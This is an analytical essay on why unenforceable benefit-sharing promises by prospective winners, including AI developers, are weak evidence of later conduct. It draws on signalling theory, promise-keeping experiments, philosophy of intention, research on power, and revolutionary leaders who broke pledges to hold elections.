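# Why stated intentions of prospective technology winners are weak evidence of later conduct

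## What a promise made before winning tells an observer

People who hope to gain great power or wealth often say in advance what they will do with it. Rebel leaders promise elections, company founders promise to give their fortunes away, and developers of artificial intelligence promise to share what the technology earns. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to build AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Long before observers can check whether such a promise is kept, they have to decide how much it should change their estimate of what the speaker will do after winning.

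A *prospective winner* is a person, organisation or state that may gain decisive power or wealth but has not yet done so. A *stated intention* is a public statement of what the speaker plans to do, with no penalty for doing otherwise ("we expect to share the profits widely"). A *pledge* puts the same plan as a promise to others ("we will share the profits widely"). It sounds firmer and may weigh more on the speaker's conscience, but nobody need have the power to enforce it. A *contract* gives an identified party the right to sue if the promiser defaults. A *commitment device* is any arrangement made in advance that prevents or penalises breaking a promise, such as a contract or an irrevocable transfer of money into a trust. A *benefit-sharing promise* is a promise to pass part of the gains from a technology to people outside the winning organisation. It is a bare promise if no commitment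 device backs it.

The case for giving bare promises little weight rests on four premises:

1. Prospective winners who will keep their promises and prospective winners who will break them make much the same promises.
2. Winning changes the promiser's reasons for acting, and often changes who is in charge.
3. Winning weakens the people and institutions that could have held the promiser to the promise.
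4. A statement should move belief only as far as keepers are likelier than breakers to make it, so a bare promise should move belief little.

If people break promises mainly because their situation changes, then someone who will later break a promise has no reason to sound different today from someone who will keep it, because both now intend to keep it. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the best one later.

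### How far a promise should move belief

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An observer who starts with some odds on the claim multiplies them by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that a certain AI developer will share its gains. Suppose also that 95% of developers that end up sharing promised to do so beforehand, and that 80% of those that end up not sharing promised it too. Out of 1,000 such developers, 300 would share, and 285 of them would have promised. The other 700 would not share, and 560 of them would have promised. So 285 of the 845 developers that promised, or about 34%, would keep their word. The promise raises the observer's estimate only from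 30% to about 34% because developers that share are only about 1.2 times as likely to have promised as those that don't.

Now suppose the developer makes a sacrifice that 60% of sharers would make but only 10% of non-sharers would. The ratio is 6. Of the same 1,000 developers, 180 sharers and 70 non-sharers make the sacrifice, so an observer's belief that the developer will share rises from 30% to 72%. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers, and there have been too few decisive technologies to do so.

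This calculation depends only on the gap between the two groups, not on how solemn the promise is. When nearly everyone promises, an observer learns more from a refusal than from a promise. In the example, 15 sharers and 140 non-sharers make no promise, so a developer that declines to promise has only about a 10% chance of sharing.

A promise can be weak evidence of later conduct without being evidence of bad faith. In the example, the promise raised belief by four points. It could lower belief only if breakers promised more often than keepers, which the argument does not require. The ratio also does not measure sincerity, because the breakers include founders who meant every word at thirty and went back on it at fifty, as well as founders who were lying all along. An observer can therefore give a promise little weight without calling the founder a liar.

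### When free talk still informs

Whether keepers and breakers really make the same promises depends partly on their incentives, and economists have a well-developed theory of these. They call a message *cheap talk* if sending it uses none of the sender's resources and commits the sender to nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still have value, because people act on them and the speaker may care a great deal about how they act.

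Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. Rayco wants able people in a demanding job and less able people in an undemanding one. If Sally wants the same match, because she would be bored in a job that is too easy or overwhelmed in one that is too hard, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her without any proof or expense. Farrell and Rabin then change one number, so that the demanding job pays Sally well even if she is bad at it. She now wants that job and will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco does best to ignore the claim. The lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general result that if the sender always wants the same response from the receiver, no equilibrium (no stable pattern of talking and listening) carries any information.

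*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the case between these, where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat, and proves that the speaker then reports, in effect, only a broad range in which the truth lies. A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a developer will share some fraction of its gains, anywhere from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and would like the public to believe the fraction is 0.1 higher than it is. It dislikes being overestimated beyond that as much as it dislikes being underestimated, perhaps because large expectations would be awkward later. Exact claims cannot work, since every developer would add 0.1, listeners would subtract it, and developers would then add more. But the public can rely on a vaguer system in which developers below 0.3 say "a little" and those above 0.3 say "a lot". It then estimates 0.15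 or 0.65, the averages for the two groups. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the public to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it does equally well with either claim. One at 0.2 would like the public to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "a little".

If the wish to exaggerate is *b* instead of 0.1, the dividing line falls at ½ − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is ¼, and from that point on no message is informative. Cheap talk can therefore convey less as the interests of speaker and listener move apart, and nothing well before they are fully opposed.

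Farrell and Rabin give two tests for statements of intention, such as promises. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants listeners to believe it if and only if it is true. It is *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when said to a friend the speaker hopes to dine with. In another example, Susan and Roberto are partners in a joint venture, and each chooses high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan says that she will work hard. Her statement is not self-signalling, because she wants Roberto to believe it whatever she plans to do. It is not self-committing either, because she earns more by slacking whatever he does.

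A typical benefit-sharing promise looks a lot like Susan's. A prospective winner benefits now from the trust of recruits, regulators and the public, whether or not it will share later. Once it has won, having been believed gives it no reason to share. This is good theoretical support for the premise that prospective winners who will keep their promises and those who will break them promise the same things.

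There are exceptions, which follow from the same theory. A promise to give away most of the profits may please the public but put off investors, so even a developer that doesn't intend to share could lose funding by making it. A developer that will still need the same listeners after winning also has a reason to keep its word. Farrell and Rabin also doubt that real people are as ruthless as those in the models. In one of their examples, a hunter wants a companion to expect cooperation even if the hunter plans to defect, so in strict theory the companion should ignore the hunter's assurances. They suspect the assurances would still influence the companion considerably.

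### What makes an act a good signal

If words do not separate those who will keep a promise from those who will break it, an act that requires sacrifice might. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the classic treatment, shows that sacrifice alone is not enough. A signal distinguishes people only if it requires less sacrifice from those who have the hidden quality than from those who lack it. Otherwise everyone faces the same calculation and makes the same choice.

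In Spence's example, employers would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to a less productive one, but cannot tell them apart. An amount of schooling *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the productive worker half that. If employers pay 2 to anyone with schooling of at least 1.5 and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by going to school, which is more than the 1 available without it. The less productive worker would get only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so does not enrol. Schooling then sorts the two perfectly, even though in this model it teaches nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect. At a requirement of 0.8, the sorting fails because the less productive worker would get 1.2 with schooling and so enrols too.

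Both parts of this apply to promises. A large gift to charity today costs a rich founder the same whether or not the founder will share a much larger fortune later, so on its own it does little to show which founders will share. Giving outsiders an enforceable claim on future profits costs a developer almost nothing if it was going to share them anyway, and a great deal if it was not. The cost must also exceed what someone who would break the promise gains from being believed. In Spence's example that gain is 1. For an organisation that wants governments and the public to let it build a decisive technology, the gain could be enormous, so gestures that look generous by ordinary standards may still be worth making insincerely.

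### The promise experiments

The best evidence against dismissing nonbinding promises comes from laboratory experiments, where people keep them far more often than selfish players would. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had anonymous pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game once. Player A could stay out, and then each player received $5. If A came in, player B chose between two options. "Don't Roll" gave B $14 and A nothing. "Roll" gave B $10, and a die roll gave A a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. A was not told which option B had chosen, so an A who received nothing could not tell betrayal from bad luck. In some sessions, B could first send A a nonbinding written message.

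A selfish B would never Roll, with or without messages. But in the version that paid $5 each for staying out, 44% of Bs chose Roll when they could not write and 67% when they could. In the version that paid $7 each, the share rose from 25% to 49%. Over both versions, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to Roll did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33%). In the terms of the earlier example, 73% of those who cooperated had promised, compared with 26% of those who did not cooperate. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, enough to raise a 30% belief that B will cooperate to 55%. The ratio differed greatly between the versions, however, at about 1.5 in the $5 version and 5 in the $7 version, with some 40 to 50 people in each.

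Concern about what an outside observer might think does not seem to explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun under a double-blind procedure designed to rule out that concern, and the data were statistically indistinguishable from the original data.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) has the design that most resembles a prospective winner's position. In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs before a random draw gave one of each pair sole power over the money. The choice was the same as before, but in euros: keep 14 and leave the other with nothing, or Roll, which meant taking 10 and giving the other a five-in-six chance of 12. Most people promised in their messages to Roll if the draw favoured them. Among draw winners who still faced the partner they had written to, 73% of those who had promised chose Roll, compared with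 52% of those who had not.

An observer could have learned little from that 21-point gap, because four out of five had promised. A promise preceded 227 of the 266 decisions to Roll (85%) and 82 of the 118 decisions not to (69%). The ratio is about 1.2, so a promise would raise a 30% belief that someone will Roll to 34%, as it did with the invented numbers for AI developers. Promises were more informative among Charness and Dufwenberg's subjects because nearly half of them had promised nothing, and most of those went on to keep the money. Whether keepers and breakers promise at similar rates therefore depends on how many future breakers make no promise, and few will stay silent where the public expects a promise from every contender.

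Promises can count for more than a likelihood ratio suggests, because the ratio picks out who keeps promises but leaves out any effect that promising has on the promiser. Vanberg also ran the game without messages, and 51% rolled, against 74% in a comparable treatment with messages. Giving one's word apparently changes what some people do. How much a promise should raise an observer's estimate therefore depends on where the prior came from. If the 30% is the record of past winners who nearly all promised, it already includes any effect of promising, and one more promise adds little. If it is the record of winners who promised nothing, the observer should raise the estimate by more.

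Vanberg's main purpose was to find out why promises work, and the answer bears on what happens when leaders change. After the messages, the experimenter gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had told the new partner, but the partners did not know. Deciders who had made a promise before the switch rolled 54% of the time when the new partner had received a promise from someone else, and 52% of the time when the new partner had received none. They understood that a partner who had been promised something expected more, but this made no measurable difference. People felt bound by their own promise to the particular person they had made it to. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge to humanity has not made a promise to anyone, and on this evidence would feel little of the obligation that led Vanberg's deciders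 to keep theirs.

### From fourteen dollars to a fortune

The obvious doubt about all this is the money. Breaking a promise in these games gains the breaker four dollars or four euros. Whether the results survive at a million times the stakes depends partly on why people keep promises. Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt that grows with the disappointment one causes. In their model B rolls if

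14 − γ × 10τ < 10

where τ is how strongly B thinks A expects a Roll and γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. Multiply every payoff by a million and the condition is unchanged, because the guilt has grown as fast as the temptation. If instead breaking one's word carries a fixed discomfort, worth perhaps ten dollars to avoid, a large enough prize swamps it. Vanberg's switched partners count against the guilt explanation and for a plain preference for keeping one's word. His experiment leaves open whether that preference grows with the stakes.

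The British game show *Golden Balls* offers a partial test. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists, who played in pairs for jackpots that averaged £13,416 and reached £100,150. After a chance to talk, each player secretly chose to split or steal. If both split, they shared the jackpot; if one stole, that player took it all; if both stole, neither got anything. Cooperation fell from 73% for jackpots up to £500 to about 45% for larger ones, then stayed roughly level. Contestants who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so, and no other trait or circumstance in the data predicted the choice as well.

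The table compares these results with the worked example. The *Golden Balls* row is approximate because it assumes the 31-point gap held across the whole sample.

| Evidence | Seen among keepers | Seen among breakers | Likelihood ratio | A 30% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, illustrative numbers | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Promise, Vanberg | 85% | 69% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Promise, van den Assem and colleagues | 68% | 37% | 1.8 | 44% |
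| Promise, Charness and Dufwenberg | 73% | 26% | 2.9 | 55% |
| Costly act, illustrative numbers | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |

So promises remain informative when large sums are at stake, but the ones that predicted splitting were explicit and unambiguous. Van den Assem and colleagues did not count "You can trust me" or "I came here to split". *Malleable Lies* (2019), a later analysis of a high-stakes game show, found that conditional or merely implied statements went with less cooperation. The proposed explanation is that people who plan to defect dislike outright lies, so they choose words they can later interpret as true. Van den Assem and colleagues also cite earlier work on a Dutch show, by Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, in which promises predicted cooperation when players volunteered them but not when the host drew them out. And when Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, replaced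 free writing with a ready-made promise that B could only send or withhold, it did much less to increase cooperation. A general assurance that everyone will benefit, given because a journalist or legislator asked for one, resembles the weaker promises in all three findings.

Even £100,000 is a very small prize compared with control of a decisive technology. In all these games, the promiser also knew the payoffs when speaking and chose soon afterwards, facing the same payoffs. A prospective winner may wait ten years and then decide in circumstances that nobody described in advance, through an organisation whose members mostly joined after the promise. That should make real promises weaker evidence than laboratory ones. Reputation has the opposite effect, because a company or government that breaks its word can lose customers, staff and allies, a risk that anonymous students don't face. This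 deterrent lasts at least as long as the company or government still needs them.

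## Why sincere intentions change after winning

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

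The Russian heir sincerely intends to give his land away and knows his own mind better than any observer could, yet he doesn't trust his intention to last. An outsider knows less and so has no reason to be more confident. A founder who convinces the public that a promise is sincere has shown that it is not a lie, but a sincere intention can still change. The heir's signed document is much better evidence than his intention, for the reason Spence's model of schooling gives. An heir who will still want to give the land away loses little by signing, while one who will want to keep it loses a whole estate.

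### Whether the later self wrongs the earlier one

Suppose at fifty the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, and her husband now says he releases her. Parfit thinks she could still reasonably feel bound. In his view, a person's survival over time consists in psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can weaken by degrees. The man who now asks for the land may have so little in common with the young man she made the promise to that he has no power to release her. If so, she would betray the young man by consenting.

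*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that his world might be much harder to live in than he thinks. One obvious difficulty is that if the older man really is someone else, the young man has given away another person's land. A winner could also argue, contrary to what the Russian wanted, that the idealist who made the pledge no longer exists, so nobody is left to keep it.

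The question matters less when the promise is to other people. Parfit's Russian promises the peasants nothing. If he had promised them the land and they had turned down other work to stay on the estate, they would have a complaint against him at fifty, however much he had changed. A change of mind may explain why someone broke a promise, but people want promises from each other largely to guard against such changes.

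### Four ways a sincere promise fails

A founder may sincerely promise to give the public half the profits from a future technology, yet the promise may go unkept for several reasons. The founder's incentives may change even if their values don't, because the promise has already brought in the recruits and goodwill the company needed, and sharing the profits no longer helps the founder get what they want. The founder's values may also change, so that they care less about strangers or feel they deserve the fortune. Circumstances may change so that keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to help. Finally, the founder may die, retire or lose a boardroom vote, leaving the decision to someone who never made the promise.

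These causes often occur together, and the people involved may not know which is at work. A founder with a new reason to keep the money, for example, will probably notice new arguments for keeping it. But each cause requires different safeguards, and people deserve different amounts of blame for each. Only a change of circumstances gives the founder a good reason to change plans.

### Time inconsistency

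A sincere plan can fail even if the planner learns nothing new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz traced one form of this problem to the way people discount the future. People who discount later costs and benefits at a constant rate will stick to their plans, but if they give extra weight to whatever is immediate, their ranking of two options can reverse as the date approaches. Suppose a founder counts today's sacrifices double, and giving would bring later satisfaction worth more than the sacrifice but less than twice as much. Because giving then always looks worthwhile next year but never today, the founder can honestly plan, every year, to start next year. Strotz's remedies were to bind oneself in advance or to make only plans that one's later self will want to carry out.

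Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that intentions can change even without impatience. One of their examples is patents. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the promise is no longer needed to encourage it, and the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. Although its aim is still to benefit the public, a government that does what is best at each moment will then withdraw the protection, unless it also cares about future inventors.

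The same thing can happen to a benefit-sharing promise. Suppose a technology will earn its developer 100 with a government's help and 40 without it, and the government will help only if it expects the developer to share 30. Beforehand, the developer's best available plan is to get the help and share, which leaves it with 70 instead of 40. Once the help has arrived, the developer can keep all 100 by not sharing. It will keep its word only if it would lose more than 30, in customers, staff or peace of mind, by breaking it. A government that expects the developer to break its word will refuse to help, leaving the developer with 40. The developer would therefore gain from giving up its freedom to choose later, and should be willing to pay up to 30 for an arrangement that binds it to share.

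### Intending what one will have no reason to do

It is unclear whether the developer in this example could even be sincere. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether the person has the intention at midnight. If they do, the money will be in their bank account hours before the time for drinking, and they will then be free not to drink.

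By the next afternoon, the person will have already won or lost the money, and will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Anyone who realizes this at midnight expects not to drink, and so doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it in the morning also fails, because someone who plans to change their mind doesn't really intend to drink. In Kavka's story, the person's son suggests creating outside incentives to drink, including a promise to someone who would refuse to release the person from it. The Russian made this arrangement with his wife, but the billionaire's contract forbids it.

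Kavka concludes that people cannot intend things at will, just as they cannot believe things at will, because "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action". The difficulty, according to Mele (1992) in *Intentions, reasons, and beliefs*, is that the person seems to have an excellent reason to intend an act and no reason to do it.

Many readers resist this conclusion. *On the Rationalist*, a later paper about the puzzle, sets out Kavka's reasoning and grants that the result is counter-intuitive, because it seems that anyone could form the intention for a million dollars. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting it and following through leaves one better off than never adopting it. A person who reasoned this way could intend to drink, and then would drink. Kavka allows that the offer would be easier for people who take pride in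 never releasing themselves from a promise, because they would have a reason to drink. Some of the people in Vanberg's experiment who gave up four euros to keep their word to a stranger may be like that.

If Kavka is right, a developer that clearly sees it will have no reason to share cannot sincerely intend to share, so a sincere promiser must expect to have a reason when the time comes. That expectation may be correct, because the promiser is stubborn about keeping promises or cares about the beneficiaries, or it may be mistaken about how winning will feel and what it will make possible. Sincerity is therefore evidence of the speaker's own forecast, but most prospective winners have never held the power they are making forecasts about.

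### How far intentions carry into behaviour

Psychologists have measured how well intentions predict behaviour in more ordinary settings. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, so differences in intention account for about 28% of the differences in behaviour. But a correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour, because upbringing or habits might produce both. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collects 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions and compared their later behaviour with a control group's.

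The treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but better behaviour than only about 64%. In a later meta-analysis of exercise experiments, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found that changes in intention had even less effect on behaviour. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review by Sheeran and Webb, adds that statistical simulations also suggest that changing intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

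Intentions do affect conduct, but much of a change in intention does not carry through to behavior. These numbers can't be used to estimate the chance that a founder will keep a pledge, because the experiments measured the effect of strengthening intentions across a group. The participants also faced different problems from a winner's. Someone who intends to exercise and doesn't may be tired or forgetful, whereas a winner can hire staff to provide reminders. But winners often gain a new reason to abandon their intentions partway through, which most participants did not.

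### What power does to people

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested people who stated a standard and then received power. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked business students in Switzerland how a "responsible leader" should divide points, worth real money, with a follower. The leader could accept a default of 100 points and give the follower 70, choose 90 each, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. About 81% endorsed the default, 16% the equal split and 3% the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the results.

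They then made 168 of the students leaders for three stages of five rounds each. The rules stayed the same for 96 of these leaders. The other 72, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third, they also gained a new option that paid the leader 250 and each of the three followers 10.

Of the 168 leaders, 161 had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among these 161, 44 of the 94 with little power (47%) never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power (19%). Because almost all the leaders had endorsed the same standard, an observer could have predicted very little about a particular leader's conduct from what that leader had said.

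The students had said what a leader should do, but had not promised to do it themselves. Power also may not have changed anyone's values. When the favoured leaders gained followers but no new option, the estimated chance that they would choose selfishly in all five rounds rose only from 20% to 25%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 39% once they could take 150 extra points instead of 50. That looks at least as much like a response to a bigger temptation as like corruption of character. When a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders with more followers may have felt they were doing less damage to each person.

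A partial replication supports the temptation reading. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) tested 149 student leaders using the payoffs from a one-decision version of the experiment. In the original version, Bendahan and colleagues estimated that adding either two followers or a very selfish option raised the chance of a selfish choice from 39% to about 60%, and that adding both raised it to 78%. In the replication, 37 of the 73 leaders with the extra option chose selfishly (51%), compared with 19 of the 76 without it (25%). Extra followers made no such difference, with 36% of leaders with three followers choosing selfishly, compared with 39% of those with one. When Giurge and colleagues included some leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant.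 They suggest that leaders may choose less selfishly when they can tell who their followers are.

Character might protect some promisers. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. DeCelles and colleagues traced this to attention. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less alert to it. Bendahan and colleagues used a personality test to measure a different trait, honesty. Honest leaders started out less selfish, but the study did not detect a smaller effect of power on them. Because the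 two studies measured different traits, both results can be right.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pools 813 samples with 269,534 participants and finds that power is associated with more positive emotion, more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. Like the other larger reviews, it does not show that power simply makes people worse. Its lead author, Tyler Sabey, says in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that power is like caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have, including helpful ones. If he is right, observers should give more weight to how a founder has used small amounts of power than to what the founder says about using large amounts.

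Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 effects from 48 papers and found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power on helping, giving and cooperating. Power was associated with more generous behaviour, by about 0.75 standard deviations, when other people could see it. When they could not, the estimate was negative but not quite statistically significant. This difference needs confirming, because the two estimates rest on only 10 and 13 effects, and some of the individual effects that Zhu and colleagues list have signs that contradict their confidence intervals. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports contrary evidence from one study of 150 people, in which those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game.

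Some of the older research is weak. Many experiments tried to make people feel powerful by asking them to remember a time when they had power, which may have hinted at the behaviour the researchers expected. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data in many studies, co-authored one of the most relevant papers, on whether power makes people condemn cheating while cheating more themselves. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online bibliography, flags the paper but adds that, according to the paper's lead author, the committee investigating Stapel cleared it.

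The best-supported finding is that people take more for themselves when they have the discretion to take more. Hour-long laboratory experiments can't show whether years of real power change what people value.

### When someone else decides

Even if a promiser's values do not change, they may stop mattering because the promiser has left. If a chief executive has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of remaining is about 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The successor may share the predecessor's ideals, and a board that cares about the promise can look for someone who does. But Vanberg's subjects were moved by a wish to keep their own word, which a successor lacks because someone else made the promise. Parfit's suggestion that the promiser no longer exists can be literally true of an organisation under new management, though it sounds strained when the same man has merely grown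 older.

An organisation can owe things that its current leaders never promised, such as debts their predecessors took on. Creditors can go to court to recover those debts, so the new leaders' feelings about them hardly matter. But when no one can enforce a promise, whether the organisation keeps it may depend entirely on how its new leaders feel about it.

### Betrayal and justified revision

Sometimes breaking a promise is the right thing to do. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a man who borrows weapons from a friend should not return them if the friend has since gone mad. A developer might promise everyone free access to a technology and then discover that a few users could start epidemics with it. The people who were going to benefit would presumably want the developer to hold back. The case is different when a developer promises half its profits and later announces that the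 money will do more good in its own next project. It might be right, but it gains from the change, and it hasn't asked the people who are giving up their share.

A revision is more likely to be justified if informed beneficiaries would agree to it and if it stays as close as possible to the original promise. For example, the developer with the dangerous technology could restrict access and still pay out the money it earns. Suspicion is reasonable if the new circumstances cancel the whole obligation and leave the winner with everything.

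Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a winner has honestly revised their plans or betrayed a promise, because the winner will say in both cases that circumstances have changed. This explanation is therefore no better as evidence than the original promise, and the winner may sincerely believe it either way.

The Russian's arrangement deals with this better than an irrevocable gift would. He asks his wife to refuse whenever he changes his mind, but the reason he gives her applies only if he has lost his ideals. Suppose a new law meant that peasants who accepted the land would also inherit ruinous debts. She could conclude that the young man would have wanted to wait, and agree to revoke the document. An irrevocable gift would go ahead anyway. But she may judge badly, or he may persuade her to revoke the document when she shouldn't.

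### Multiplying the chances

A rough calculation shows how these risks add up. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a promiser is sincere, and a 0.6 chance that a sincere promiser's values last, so that the promiser still wants to share after winning. Suppose also that such a person has a 0.6 chance of still being in charge and, if in charge, a 0.8 chance of being able to deliver. The chance that everything goes right is

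0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.23

These numbers are illustrative, and other reasonable guesses would give quite different answers. In this calculation, though, the result depends little on sincerity. If an observer became certain that the promiser was sincere, the result would rise only from 0.23 to 0.29. It would rise to 0.38 if the promise could survive any change of leadership, and to 0.64 if it could also survive a change of values.

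Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, founders whose values last might fight harder to stay in charge, and if their chance of staying were 0.8, the total would be 0.31. If instead investors tend to remove founders who insist on giving profits away, the chance might be 0.4 and the total 0.15. The probability that values last also has to account for new incentives, since a founder can care about the public just as much as before and still decide that sharing now means giving up too much. Dividing almost any outcome into enough steps and giving each a middling probability can make it look unlikely, so the result deserves less confidence than its two decimal places suggest.

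The calculation also counts only one way for the public to receive its share. Someone who promised insincerely may still share because a law or contract requires it, and a successor may share out of conviction or under public pressure. If sharing happened anyway in a fifth of the cases where the chain breaks, its overall chance would be about 0.38 instead of 0.23.

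## Revolutionary and coup leaders who promised to hand over power

A leader who no longer wants to keep a promise may still do so if others can punish the leader for breaking it, but winning can remove those people. Armed takeovers test this most clearly, because someone who has captured a state can disarm, jail or outlaw anyone who might object. The promises are also fairly easy to check, because it is clear whether an election took place by the promised date.

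### Four famous cases

When the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd in November 1917, they called their government provisional and said it would serve until a Constituent Assembly met. In the election for the Assembly, which began later that month, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mostly from peasants, won considerably more. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, and the government dissolved it after one overnight session. Lenin argued, among other things, that the candidate lists predated a split among the Socialist Revolutionaries, so the result no longer showed what voters wanted. Rosa Luxemburg, a German Marxist who supported the revolution, wrote later that year that the remedy was a new election. No one could force the government to hold one. The Bolsheviks had outlawed the main liberal party in December, soldiers had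 fired on a march in support of the Assembly on the day it opened, and most Socialist Revolutionary voters lived in villages far from the capital.

In July 1957, while still a guerrilla, Fidel Castro signed a manifesto with the economist Felipe Pazos and the politician Raúl Chibás, promising that a provisional government would hold general elections after one year and hand power to the winner immediately. He took power in January 1959, and by that spring he was saying that the revolution had to come before elections. At the May Day rally of 1960 he dismissed elections altogether, and Cuba has not held a competitive national one since. By the time of that rally, he had forced out President Manuel Urrutia, replaced Pazos as head of the central bank with Che Guevara, and jailed Huber Matos, a rebel commander who had protested against communist influence. Pazos and Chibás both went into exile.

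Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led Iran's revolution, told foreign reporters in France in the autumn of 1978 that the clergy would guide the government but not run it, and that he himself would not govern. Mehdi Bazargan, the lay prime minister, resigned in November 1979. The next month, Iranians approved a constitution that placed a senior religious scholar above the elected president, and Khomeini took that position for life. The authorities confined Ayatollah Shariatmadari, a senior cleric who opposed the constitution, to his house. Khomeini kept clerics out of the presidency at first, but one won it in October 1981, after Khomeini had dismissed the first president. He later said that he had been wrong to think laymen could be left in charge.

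An observer in 1978 could have learned more about Khomeini's intentions from his 1970 lectures than from the interviews. In the lectures, he argued to his students that Islamic jurists ought to govern. He volunteered that view to his followers, but gave the assurances to journalists who asked for them. Similarly, on the Dutch game show, promises that the host elicited from players did not predict what the players did.

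Yoweri Museveni, whose rebel army captured Uganda's capital in January 1986, said that year that Africa's problem was leaders who overstay in power. Many Ugandans heard this as a promise to leave, though he had only criticised others. He later said he meant leaders who stay without winning elections. His government did set itself a four-year limit, but in 1989 it added five more years. He was still president in March 2026, when Yekple and Mitkov (2026) noted in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* that he had pursued constitutional amendments to remove term and age limits. Until 2005 his government let opposition parties exist but barred them from campaigning as parties, so the groups best placed to object were weak when parliament voted that year to drop the term limit.

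### How revolutions remove their rivals

In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way offer an explanation for why governments like Lenin's, Castro's and Khomeini's are so hard to dislodge. Revolutionaries who try to remake a society make enemies at home and abroad, and often end up at war with them. The war may destroy the new government, as happened in Cambodia and Afghanistan. If the government survives, its leaders have usually closed ranks and built a loyal security force. The fighting has also brought down the armies, churches, monarchies and landowners that once held independent power. After that, insiders rarely defect, no independent army is left to stage a coup, and protesters have few organisations to lead them. *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) quotes their estimate that autocracies born of violent social revolution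 lasted, on average, nearly three times as long as others.

Levitsky and Way set out to explain why regimes last, but their account also helps explain how leaders can break promises, because the organisations that could bring a government down are largely the same ones that could have insisted on an election. Castro's rebels replaced the old Cuban army with their own, so by 1960 no armed body in Cuba could have held him to the manifesto. The book also has a chapter on revolutionary governments that fell early, such as the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919, so its evidence is not limited to regimes that survived.

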